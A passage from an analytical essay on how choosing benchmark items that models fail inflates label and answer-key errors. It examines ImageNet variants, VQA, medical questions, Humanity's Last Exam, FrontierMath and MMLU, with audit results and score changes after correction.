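| ImageNet-V2: at least 50 of 66 fail | 42.8% | 33.5% |
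| ImageNet-V2: all 66 fail | 66.7% | 45.7% |

The curve misses by a lot on ImageNet-A's rule because of the short list of classes. A model choosing among only 200 classes can't confuse a picture with any of the other 800, so it fails less often and fewer images survive. The short list prevents these failures about equally often on correctly and wrongly labelled images, so it makes the screen look strict without making it better at picking out label errors. When Guo let the same model choose among all 1,000 classes, three times as many images survived and 28% of them had wrong labels, within 4 points of the curve.

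Zooming also weakens the effect. Among the images that a ResNet-50 misses at first, it predicts the original label on at least one of the 324 crops for 90% of the correctly labelled images and 78% of the wrongly labelled ones. Presumably, with so many crops, one often happens to show an object that resembles the wrong label.

On ImageNet-V2, the curve fits the mild screen but predicts far too few wrong labels on the strict ones. The same happens on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, where only 0.8% of labels conflict with the most common answer of about 50 people. The strictest screens built from its best classifiers leave between 13 and 36 images, about half of which have a wrong label. These classifiers almost never miss a correctly labelled picture, so a strict screen collects few of them. Because the curve underestimates wrong labels on both new sets, a builder who relies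 on it for a fresh pool could find far more of them than expected.

Guo also tried the curve on VQA v2, which asks questions about photographs. Ten people answered each question, and the most common reply became the official answer. Guo calls an answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten gave it. A disputed answer is a sign of disagreement, but it isn't necessarily wrong. One question asks what kind of traveller would appreciate an advertisement on a bus. Three of the ten people gave the official answer, "london traveler", and the models that failed the question answered "Tourist".

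Disputed answers make up 19% of the whole sample, a median of 44% of the questions that a single model fails, and 66% of the questions that all six tested models fail. The ImageNet curve predicts these shares within 1.6 points on average. However, a model had to match the one official answer to pass, so a reasonable alternative counted as a failure. VQA's own rule accepts any answer that at least three people gave. Under that rule, disputed answers make up 77% of the questions that all six models fail, compared with a predicted 67%.

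### Released benchmarks

These experiments measure how a selection rule affects a pool of images. Builders usually check the selected images before releasing a benchmark, so its final label noise can be quite different.

*ImageNet-Hard* (2023) describes its images as ones that "remain unclassifiable, even after 324 zoom attempts" by CLIP, a widely used image–text model. About half of the 10,980 images come from ImageNet's validation set, so Guo could look up the new labels for 5,464 of them. By those labels, 32% of the 5,464 images show none of the answers the benchmark accepts. The builders had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

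The other half of ImageNet-Hard consists of sketches and photographs from other collections, which nobody had relabelled. A volunteer labelled 200 of them without seeing any model's answer, found 57 too unclear to decide, and judged the original label wrong on 41% of the rest. On test images with labels already known to be right or wrong, the volunteer missed 4 of 14 wrong labels and never faulted a correct one, so 41% is probably too low. Guo estimates that 36% of labels across the whole benchmark are wrong, or 44% after correcting for the volunteer's misses. Both figures depend partly on one person's judgment. Some labels from one source, ObjectNet, may also be right but impossible to confirm from the picture, because they record which object the photographer had placed there.

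ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers had misclassified, looks much cleaner. The volunteer judged the labels of 10% of 140 images to be wrong, compared with 11.1% for ImageNet itself, so the released benchmark shows no measurable excess of wrong labels. There could still be one, because the volunteer couldn't decide on another 60 images, and the rate could be anywhere from 7% to 37% depending on how those are counted. The right comparison may also be with ImageNet's images from the same 200 classes, 6.5% of which have wrong labels.

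Volkov and colleagues had used a different method to estimate that at least 5.8% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong. They took photographs on which two strong models agree and measured how often the agreed answer contradicts the label, then subtracted the rate at which such agreed answers are wrong on ImageNet. This assumes that the two models share mistakes no more often on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, which is doubtful for pictures chosen because a model had misclassified them.

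Guo expected more disputed answers in AdVQA than in VQA v2, because people wrote AdVQA's questions to fool a model, but found fewer (10.5% against 19.2%). After seeing the result, Guo attributed the lower rate to screening. AdVQA's builders had shown each question to two other people, with a third to break ties, and kept it only if at least two judged that it could be answered from the picture. This explanation is plausible, but AdVQA also has different pictures and question writers, which could account for the lower rate too.

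People also checked the images that ImageNet-A's screen kept, and selected clear pictures of single objects. Human checking doesn't always undo the damage of a failure screen, since ImageNet-Hard was cleaned too and a third of its ImageNet images still have no correct answer. But ImageNet-Hard had more wrong labels to remove. Of the images its rule selected from the full validation set, 54% had wrong labels, compared with 24% of those ImageNet-A's rule selected from its 200 classes, which had fewer wrong labels to begin with. With so few benchmarks, one can't say how much of the difference between the two comes from the cleaning and how much from the screen or the original pool of images.

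Guo also tested whether AI models could check the labels. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each judged whether a label fitted its picture, and an image was flagged as mislabelled if both judged that it didn't. The table compares their joint judgments with human labels. Precision is the share of flagged images that are mislabelled, and recall is the share of mislabelled images that were flagged.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
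|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, survivors of strict screens | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet, random sample | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet-Hard, images from ImageNet | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-Hard, other sources | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.33 | 0.07 |

On ImageNet-A, the models caught one of the 14 wrong labels the volunteer had found. Anyone relying on the models would have reported that 4% of ImageNet-A's labels were wrong. The models had passed Guo's accuracy thresholds on ImageNet, so passing on one set of images did not guarantee accuracy on another.

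### Scores and rankings after correction

Even if a third of a benchmark's images have no correct answer, repairing the key may not raise scores much. The effect depends on how the repair treats the old answers. Guo rescored the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard in two ways.

Lenient scoring accepts the original labels and also every class the annotators found in the picture. It raises the score of the best of the 103 classifiers from 62.5% to 70.5%. It can never lower a score, because a model still gets the point for matching an original label, even a wrong one.

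Strict scoring accepts only the classes that are in the picture and leaves out the 697 images that contain none. On the remaining 4,767 images, the same classifier's score rises from 64.3% to 65.3%. The 95% interval for this change runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points, so there may be no improvement.

The net change is small because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. A quarter of the classifier's failures became passes, which added about 9 points, and 13% of its passes became failures, which subtracted about 8. The wrong labels had therefore caused nearly equal numbers of false rejections and false acceptances. On the 697 images with no ImageNet object, the classifier had predicted the original label 50.8% of the time, probably because it had learned the labellers' mistakes.

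The scores that Volkov and colleagues report for all of ImageNet fit this explanation. With the new labels, EVA-02 gains 0.05 points, while three general-purpose models that process images and text gain between 5 and 6. The new scoring accepts any object in the picture, which should help every model, so EVA-02's near-zero gain suggests that it loses about as many undeserved points as it gains deserved ones. Similarly, in 2020, the progress of recent classifiers appeared substantially smaller on Beyer and colleagues' new labels than on the originals. The old labels therefore understate the performance of general-purpose models much more than that of classifiers trained on ImageNet.

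Rankings change less than accuracy. Under strict scoring of ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet half, the old and new orders of the 103 classifiers have a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.93, and models in the top ten move by at most two places. CLIP, whose failures defined the benchmark, stays near the bottom, moving from last place to 98th when Guo applies lenient corrections to the whole benchmark.

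Correcting the labels did reverse one conclusion about a group of models. Researchers sometimes compare a model's score on a difficult set with the score its ordinary ImageNet result would predict. On ImageNet-Hard, the 22 image–text models scored 3.7 points below that prediction with the original labels and 2.1 points above it with the corrected ones. But many of those corrections came from the two AI judges. On the half with human corrections, the shortfall only shrank, from 12.5 points to 8.4.

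### Medical exam questions

All of the evidence so far concerns pictures, but Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) make a similar comparison for text in *From Small to Large*. They gave 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks to twelve language models, the best of which scored 88.3%. All twelve models answered the same 1,448 questions correctly and missed the same 107.

On 94 of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight models chose the same answer. One question was whether the Barthel index, a scale of everyday abilities, is by itself an adequate measure of how stroke patients fare. The key is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". Other questions had garbled answer options, and one referred to a figure that the dataset does not include. Such agreement can be a sign of a wrong key, but models trained on similar text can also make the same mistake.

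The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the twelve models, audit 612 of the keys. They shuffled three groups of questions together and did not show the auditor which group a question came from or how any model had answered it. The auditor answered each question itself before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined all 136 objections, and 125 stood.

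| Questions | Audited | Wrong or outdated key | Ambiguous, or another answer equally good | Total faulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 19 | 46 | 65 (61%) |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 6 | 54 | 60 (13%) |
| All twelve models solved | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer key is wrong or outdated for 18% of the questions that every model missed, but for only about 1% of those that split the leading models. Ambiguous questions are common in both groups, which makes sense because models are marked correct more often on ambiguous questions than on questions with a wrong key.

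AI models did this audit, and no clinician has confirmed its verdicts. The auditor could not see the twelve models' answers, so it could not copy them, but its judgments are still not independent of theirs. If every model solves a question, another strong model will usually choose the keyed answer too, so it won't dispute the key. If every model misses a question because of a shared misconception, the auditor may well share it and object to a correct key. Both effects would exaggerate the difference between 61% and zero. The objection stood on 59 questions where most models had agreed on an answer other than the keyed one, and on 45 of those the reviewer gave the same answer as the models.

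However, on its first pass the auditor accepted the key for 39 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed, so it was not merely siding with the majority. The difference between the groups is also very large, and in the same direction as on ImageNet, where people did the checking. Faulty items are probably much more common among the unanimous misses, but the 61% figure itself is less reliable.

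Finding no faults in 60 solved questions is weak evidence that solved questions are clean. Even if the auditor never missed a fault, the true rate could be as high as about 5%, or some 70 of the 1,448 items. The researchers also left out 1,076 questions on which the four leading models agreed but the twelve did not all succeed or all fail. The auditor found the 125 faulted questions by looking in the most suspicious places, so they don't give a noise rate for the four benchmarks.

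Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The order of the models stayed the same, except that two DeepSeek models previously tied at 86.83% now differed by 0.3 points. The 107 questions that every model missed could not have affected the order, since every model lost the same number of points on them.

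## What happened when exam questions were chosen because models failed them?

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists entirely of questions that AI models failed in a screening test. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, collected the questions from nearly 1,000 experts because leading models already scored above 90% on older exams. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

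Experts each submitted a question with an answer and a worked solution. The submission site then tested text-only questions on six leading models, including OpenAI's o1, and questions with images on four. If the answer was a word, number or formula, every model had to get it wrong for the question to pass. On multiple-choice questions, one model was allowed to be right, in case it had guessed.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped the writers improve these questions, and about 6,000 remained as candidates. According to Scale AI, the first release had 3,000 questions. The final public set has 2,500, and the organisers keep others private.

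Reviewers did not have to check a worked solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. They mainly judged whether a question followed the guidelines, which asked for precise wording and a single correct answer. So for many questions, only the writer had to make sure the answer key was right.

### How a wrong key passes the screen

Suppose a chemist submits a question whose correct answer is 4. If the chemist enters 4, the models answer correctly and the site rejects the question. If the chemist miscounts and enters 5, the site marks the models' correct answers as wrong and sends the question to reviewers, who may not redo the count. The chemist has no reason to suspect a mistake, because a very hard question with a correct answer would also have been sent to reviewers.

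The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone with an accepted question. They chose the winners for quality, so the prizes didn't directly reward wrong answer keys. But a question was eligible only if the models failed it, and a writer could meet that condition more easily through a mistake in the key than by writing a question that was truly too hard for o1. Writers could also revise a question and try again, and each new version was another chance for a mistake.

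FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, blames this incentive for what it calls "gotcha" questions. One asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson. Laboratories have made only five atoms of this element. Chemists predict that it would be a solid, and some doubt that it would behave like a noble gas.

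About 19% of the attempts survived the screen. If 5% of all attempts had a wrong answer key and the models never matched one, then by the formula for failure screens, wrong keys would make up 27% of the survivors. The real increase was probably smaller, because the 70,000 attempts presumably include repeated tries at the same question, and models do sometimes match a wrong key.

The audits described below cover only questions that passed the screen, so they can't show how much the screen raised the error rate. Some of the errors would presumably have occurred without the screen, since HLE's questions are hard to write and the review was light.

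The screen is also part of the reason that the best models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly in HLE's first reported results. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, but their failures had helped to select the questions, and the organisers acknowledge that the low scores were partly by design. DeepSeek R1, which was not in the screen, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, so low scores were not limited to the six models used for screening. But a wrong answer key lowers a new model's score just as a hard question does, so R1's result doesn't show that the questions were hard.

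### The organisers' own checks

Before the release, the organisers recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. When a student flagged an error, the student, the question's writer and the organisers discussed it until they agreed. The organisers then looked for similar problems in other questions, such as answers that depend on rounded numbers, and removed or rewrote those questions. A second audit of 200 new questions led to a final estimate of 15.4% for what they call the expert disagreement rate, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

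After the release, the organisers offered rewards for reports of major errors through a bug bounty that ran until 21 March 2025. They checked each report by hand and consulted the question's writer when necessary. A bounty can remove many errors, but it does not give an error rate, because nobody knows which questions the volunteers checked and found correct.

### 29%, 25% or 18%?

FutureHouse published its own audit in July 2025, four months after the bounty closed. It reported that 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers with "directly conflicting evidence ...". According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the audit combined human review with AI analysis, and FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

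The organisers responded with a review of biology, chemistry and health questions. They found a disagreement rate of about 18% when several experts reviewed each question and the question's writer could reply. When one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed, the rate rose to 25%. The organisers consider this method and result close to FutureHouse's.

The definition matters a great deal for a question that asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating. The options include nectar, fungus, and the pollen, leaves and aphids of New Zealand plants. The correct answer, according to the key, is nectar. The question's writer explains that several papers record snakeflies feeding on nectar, and rules out the New Zealand options because no snakefly has ever been found there.

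FutureHouse could not find any record of snakeflies eating nectar. It disputed the answer key because a study of the stomach contents of snakeflies and related insects reported aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar. If one reviewer's objection is enough to mark a question as faulty, this question fails whenever a single reviewer doesn't find the supporting papers. The writer may be able to answer the objection by producing those papers if reviewers confer and the writer can reply. The organisers mention cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. They also argue that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, and that outside reviewers wrongly judged these as if they were open-ended. By that standard, nectar could be the correct answer even if there is little evidence for it.

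(The worked solution has a slip of its own, because snakeflies were introduced to New Zealand around 1900 but never became established. That doesn't affect the key.)

Both approaches can go wrong. Reviewers who search the literature may reject a correct answer that comes from unpublished laboratory experience, which HLE deliberately includes, or accept a wrong answer that no paper contradicts. Reviewers who discuss a question with its writer hear from the person who knows it best, but that person has a prize or co-authorship at stake. In the organisers' review, about 72% of the questions with at least one dissenter remained disputed after discussion. If the same share of FutureHouse's objections survived discussion, its 29% estimate would fall to 21%.

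The organisers say that this level of disagreement is similar to that of other well-known benchmarks, including VQA, which asks questions about photographs. This defence is weak because people can reasonably describe a photograph in different ways, whereas HLE's answers are supposed to be "unambiguous and easily verifiable". The organisers expect models to reach a "noise ceiling" on the original exam eventually, and they have announced HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version for researchers to move to.

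### Physics questions

Physics answers are often easier to check than facts about an insect's diet, because a reviewer can redo the derivation. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, needed reliable physics questions for a study of how well models check each other's reasoning. They started with HLE's 228 physics questions and kept those that were text-only, had an exact answer and required several steps of reasoning. They read the remaining 99 closely and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Yeadon is an HLE contributor, and the team reported the errors to the organisers.

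The 16 do not include every fault. Of the 90 questions set aside for the main study, the team corrected the answer keys of 14 and dropped another 11. Some of the dropped questions were inconsistent or described imaginary laws of physics too loosely to give a single answer. Others had several defensible answers. One of these used Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of load cycles it survives. Solving it requires a value for the maximum number of cycles. The answer key uses 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard, so a model that uses 1 million is marked wrong even if its reasoning is sound.

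If all 11 dropped questions were faulty, as these reasons suggest, 25 of the 90 (28%) had a fault in the question or the key. The rate falls to 16% if ambiguous questions don't count, much as in biology and chemistry.

| Review | Questions | What counts as a fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE organisers | Sample of the whole exam | Experts disagree with the key after discussion | 15.4% |
| HLE organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree with the key after discussion | about 18% |
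| HLE organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert disagrees | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only biology and chemistry | Published evidence contradicts the key | 29% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Multi-step physics | Key is incorrect or unphysical | 16% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Multi-step physics | Key is wrong or question is defective | 28% |

### A repaired version of the exam

In February 2026, Zhai and colleagues released HLE-Verified, for which they checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. Several models also tried each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the answer key. In-house experts then accepted 668 questions without changes.

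The team then tried to repair the rest. Two groups of experts independently proposed corrections, models generated others, and in-house experts chose from these or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The team published the remaining 689 as an "uncertain" set, with the reasons for its doubts.

More than 27% of HLE may be sound. A question could be revised because of a mistake in its worked solution, which does not affect scores. Questions were also often marked uncertain because of the reviewers' own limits. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it could check answers reliably. Among the engineering and humanities questions not initially accepted, it marked about three-quarters of the worked solutions uncertain and almost none definitely wrong.

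The scores are a better guide to how many revisions mattered. The team ran models on the text-only questions before and after repair, and reported separate results for those whose question or answer had changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 10.0 points on the full text-only set. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of that set. Most of the other models' results imply the same share.

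Some of these changes only fixed formatting. GPT-5.2's original score on the changed questions was 28% of its score after repair. If the repairs are right and the model originally got every seriously faulty question wrong, about 72% of the changed questions had a serious fault, which is 19% of the text-only exam. The same calculation gives 16% to 22% of the exam for the other models in the table below. These estimates are close to the organisers' 15.4%, although they leave out any faults in the uncertain set.

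Wrong keys also distorted HLE's finding that models are badly overconfident. A model that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Calibration error measures the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. After the repairs, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 on the full set and from 63 to 28 on the changed questions.

### How hard were the repaired questions?

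GPT-5.2's score on the changed questions rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, while its score on the full set rose from 33.4% to 43.3%. The changed questions had looked much harder than average but turned out to be no harder, which suggests that most of their apparent difficulty came from the faults.

Some cases fit this reading. One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye, and asked where the damage was. The answer key listed the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, where the nerve originates. The question tested textbook knowledge and was hard only because its answer key was wrong.

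But the full set includes the repaired questions, so a better comparison is with the questions whose wording and answer key did not change. The last column of the table gives each model's estimated score on those questions, assuming they make up 74% of the text-only exam. The table leaves out Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max because their published scores before repair are identical on both sets, possibly because of a copying error.

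| Model | Full set, before | Full set, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after | Unchanged questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 | 31 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 | 24 |

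If faults had occurred at random and the repairs had not changed the difficulty, each model would score about the same on the repaired questions as on the unchanged ones. Gemini 3 Pro nearly does, but Grok 4.1 Fast scores 19 points higher on the repaired questions and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 16. Gemini leads Grok by 24 points on the unchanged questions but by only 6 on the repaired ones. The repaired questions are unusual in that weak models do almost as well on them as strong ones.

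One possible reason is that the repairs made questions easier. Another of the revised questions concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose text that the target model accepts or rejects. It asked how often the target accepts the proposals if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because the two copies run different routines on the graphics chip that round slightly differently. The revisers changed this to exactly 100%, the theoretical rate. The question's writer may have wanted to test practical experience, but the revised version tests a formula that most models can probably reproduce.

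Using models to help check answer keys could have the same effect. If a key is wrong but the question is easy, the models will agree on a different answer and the reviewers will notice. If the question is too hard for the models, their answers will be scattered and it will look like an ordinary hard question. Suppose 100 questions have wrong keys, and models can solve 80% of the 50 easy ones and 20% of the 50 hard ones. If reviewers find and repair 45 of the easy ones and 15 of the hard ones, models will score 65% on the repaired questions, although they can solve only 50% of all 100.

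Models may also have influenced the corrected answer keys. In the repair stage, a model that proposed corrections could see other models' earlier answers to the question. The team treated these proposals as supporting evidence, and experts made the final decision. Still, if an expert accepted a wrong answer that many models had given, those models' scores would rise even though the key had not improved.

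There is also a bias in the other direction, because the unchanged questions include most of the uncertain set, and wrong keys there lower the scores in the last column. If the uncertain set makes up 28% of the text-only exam and half of its keys are wrong, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the unchanged questions with correct keys would be about 59%, compared with 49% on the repaired ones. The repaired questions would then be harder than the rest for Gemini but still easier for Grok. The 668 questions accepted without changes would make a cleaner comparison, although models' answers helped to select those too.

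The faults probably explain most of the very low original scores on these questions. The physics reviews support this, since physicists who worked through the questions found many wrong answer keys. However, the repaired scores don't reliably measure how hard the questions were meant to be.

Everyone on the HLE-Verified team works for Alibaba, many in the group that builds the Qwen models, and Qwen3-Max was one of the models they scored. The results show no sign that the repairs favoured it. Its score on the full set rose by 8.2 points, slightly less than the average of 9.0 for the seven models with published results, and the order of the models in the table stayed the same.

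## Do harder questions get worse labels?

Nobody has clearly shown that harder questions get worse labels. A wrong answer key lowers models' scores on a question and so makes it look hard, which means a fair test needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from those scores. In FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, mathematicians rated how hard the problems were. When its builders corrected the benchmark in June 2026, they found about the same share of faulty problems in the hardest tier as in the others, but they had to remove far more of the faulty problems in the hardest tier.

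It would be surprising if difficulty had no effect at all. Chew and colleagues model the error in a human label as a sum:

error = difficulty of the item + tendencies of the annotator + circumstances of the moment.

Labeling errors can come from the item's difficulty, the annotator's tendencies, such as gaps in specialist knowledge, and circumstances, such as tiredness. Difficulty is the same for everyone who labels the item, so even skilled and careful people make mistakes on a hard one. They may also make the same mistake, and then a second opinion helps less on hard items than on easy ones.

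### Faults in FrontierMath by tier

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, built FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. According to Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson's *FrontierMath* (2024), more than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. Each answer is a large number or complicated mathematical object that a program can check and that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics.

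The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the results of the June 2026 revision, which dealt with errors in 42% of all problems.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the revision | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Faulty (corrected or removed) | 128 (43%) | 19 (38%) |
| Removed, as a share of all problems | 2% | 14% |
| Removed, as a share of faulty problems | 4% | 37% |

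The fault rate is slightly lower in Tier 4, the harder tier. But Tier 4 has only 50 problems, so the 95% interval for the difference is wide, running from 19 percentage points lower to 10 points higher. The rate of detected faults is therefore unlikely to be far higher in research-level problems, but it could be modestly higher.

The difference in removals is too large to attribute to chance. If the 12 removals had fallen at random among the 350 problems, the probability of seven or more being in Tier 4 would be less than one in a thousand. One plausible reason is that correcting an answer key requires working out the right answer, and few people can do that for a research-level problem. But Epoch may also have preferred dropping a Tier 4 problem to spending days repairing it, so the removals don't prove that the original mistakes were worse.

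The comparison has two other weaknesses. Tier 4 was added to the benchmark later, so its writers and reviewers may have worked more carefully, which would hide an effect of difficulty. The published counts also combine Tiers 1 to 3, so the total of 128 would not show it if undergraduate problems had few faults and graduate problems had many.

### From 1 in 20 to 42%

Epoch AI's early estimates of FrontierMath's error rate were far too low. In November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) put the original estimate at 7% and used 10% to be conservative. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. A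 month later, after people had checked the flags, the share of problems with errors was 42%.

Some of this increase may come from a broader definition of error, since the errors corrected in June were not necessarily fatal. The first estimate also came from an earlier version of the benchmark. But even if only a third of the problems had serious faults, and the rate was the same in 2024, the second reviewers would have caught about one in seven of the faulty problems.

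This is understandable given how hard the problems are. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, said the ones he examined "looked like things I had no idea how to solve". A reviewer who can't solve a problem can still look for mistakes in the writer's solution, but a convincing solution with one wrong step will probably pass. The only thorough check is to solve the problem again independently, which can take days.

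A measured fault rate is therefore roughly the true rate multiplied by the share of faults that reviewers catch. If the 2026 review caught 90% of the faults in Tiers 1 to 3 but only 60% of those in Tier 4, the measured rates of 43% and 38% would correspond to true rates of 47% and 63%. Harder problems would then have much worse keys despite their lower measured rate. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but reviewers probably miss more faults on harder problems. Both measured rates are therefore best treated as lower bounds, with the Tier 4 rate probably further below the true one. Epoch AI had listed no further corrections by 17 November 2026, which is weak evidence that the review missed few faults.

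Before the revision, these faults were easy to mistake for a limit on what AI could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 repeatedly on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. A single run solved 29% of them. Over 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 46% at least once, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5 percentage points. Epoch AI then gave it another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. Across all models and runs, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. Allowing for a 10% error rate in the problems and some further gains from more runs, Epoch AI concluded that about 20% of FrontierMath was probably too hard for the models of the time.

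The revision found faults in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the same as the share that no model had ever solved. The faulty problems and the unsolved ones can't match exactly, because models sometimes get credit on a faulty problem and some sound problems were surely too hard for them. But if most of the unsolved problems were faulty, little or none of the 20% remained.

### FrontierMath scores before and after

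The faults also hid part of the gap between the tiers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, before the revision, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4, which contains the research-level problems. If the model got no credit on faulty problems, it solved about 87% of the sound problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 61% of those in Tier 4, a gap of 26 points instead of 12. If it got credit on 30% of the faulty problems in each set, it solved about 65% and 43% of the sound ones, a gap of 22 points. In either case, the old scores understated the model's performance on both sets.

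Smaller repairs show which models lose points when a hard item is faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch fixed two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. The grader for one had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and from four versions or settings of GPT-5.2. The other had an error in its statement. Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at its high setting solved it. Tier 4 had 48 private problems, so each repair raised the score of each model that benefited by about two percentage points.

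GPT-5.5 had the largest reported change, with its Tier 4 score rising from 35% on the old version (17 of 48 private problems) to about 73% on the new one (about 30 of 41). That increase seems too large for a revision that corrected 12 problems. We can use these counts to calculate the most that the revision alone could have raised the score.

| Assumption | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Old score | 17 of 48 | 35% |
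| Seven problems removed, all of which the model had failed | 17 of 41 | 41% |
| It also solves 7 of the 12 corrected problems, having failed all 12 before | 24 of 41 | 59% |
| It solves all 12 corrected problems, having failed all 12 before | 29 of 41 | 71% |
| New score | about 30 of 41 | 73% |

The third row assumes that GPT-5.5 solves corrected problems at the same rate as unchanged ones, where it solved 17 of 29, so a score of about 59% is a reasonable expectation. To get near 73%, the model would have to go from failing every corrected problem to solving them all, and also gain a point elsewhere.

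Something else probably helped raise the score. Both versions have the same published prompt and the same limit of one million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Epoch increased the token budget tenfold in November 2025, but the old version's page already includes that change. Luck could explain part of the difference. In the GPT-5 experiment, a second run solved about 5% of the problems that the first had missed, which would be two problems out of 41. The two scores may also come from different model settings, since Epoch does not always run models in the same way. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that staff tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after Epoch's usual method timed out. The jump is good evidence that faults had held the score down, but it is not a reliable measure of how much.

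### Subjects within MMLU

MMLU is a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students collected from freely available online sources. It allows a comparison between subjects rather than tiers. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) describe MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset for which they had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each subject. They estimate that 6.5% of all MMLU questions are faulty, but the rate varies widely between subjects.

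| Subject | Faulty | A typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57% | The key doesn't match the textbook quiz the question came from |
| College chemistry | over 20% | Part of the question appears as the first answer option |
| Professional law | over 10% | The question doesn't name the jurisdiction |
| Formal logic | over 10% | The key accepts one formula and rejects an equivalent one |
| Global facts | over 10% | Reliable sources contradict each other |
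| Machine learning | over 10% | The wording is vague or out of date |

Few of these faults have much to do with difficulty. About a third of the virology questions have a wrong key, and many of those are simple. One is about the name for a virus outbreak that emerges suddenly and spreads across the world, and the key marks "pandemic" as wrong. Another is about the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks, and the keyed answer is to send in European and American army teams. Gema's team suspects that something went wrong when the questions were copied from the textbook, which could affect easy questions as readily as hard ones.

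Mathematics shows the same pattern, but the evidence is weak. Elementary mathematics is among the 30 subjects with the most faults, while college mathematics and college physics are not. At that end of the list, a difference of one or two questions out of 100 can change the order.

Models score higher in subjects with fewer faulty questions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation between a subject's share of sound questions and the model's score was 0.45. This doesn't show that hard subjects get worse answer keys, because wrong keys lower scores even when the questions are easy. A better test would compare fault rates with scores on the sound questions alone.

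Scores on those sound questions can differ greatly from the original scores. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to first when Gema's team dropped the faulty questions, but only 43 questions remained, so each was worth more than two percentage points. Another reported change can't be right. GPT-4 reportedly falls from 91% on all the human sexuality questions to 43% on the sound ones. That would require more than 80 of the 100 questions to be faulty, and no subject has a rate that high.

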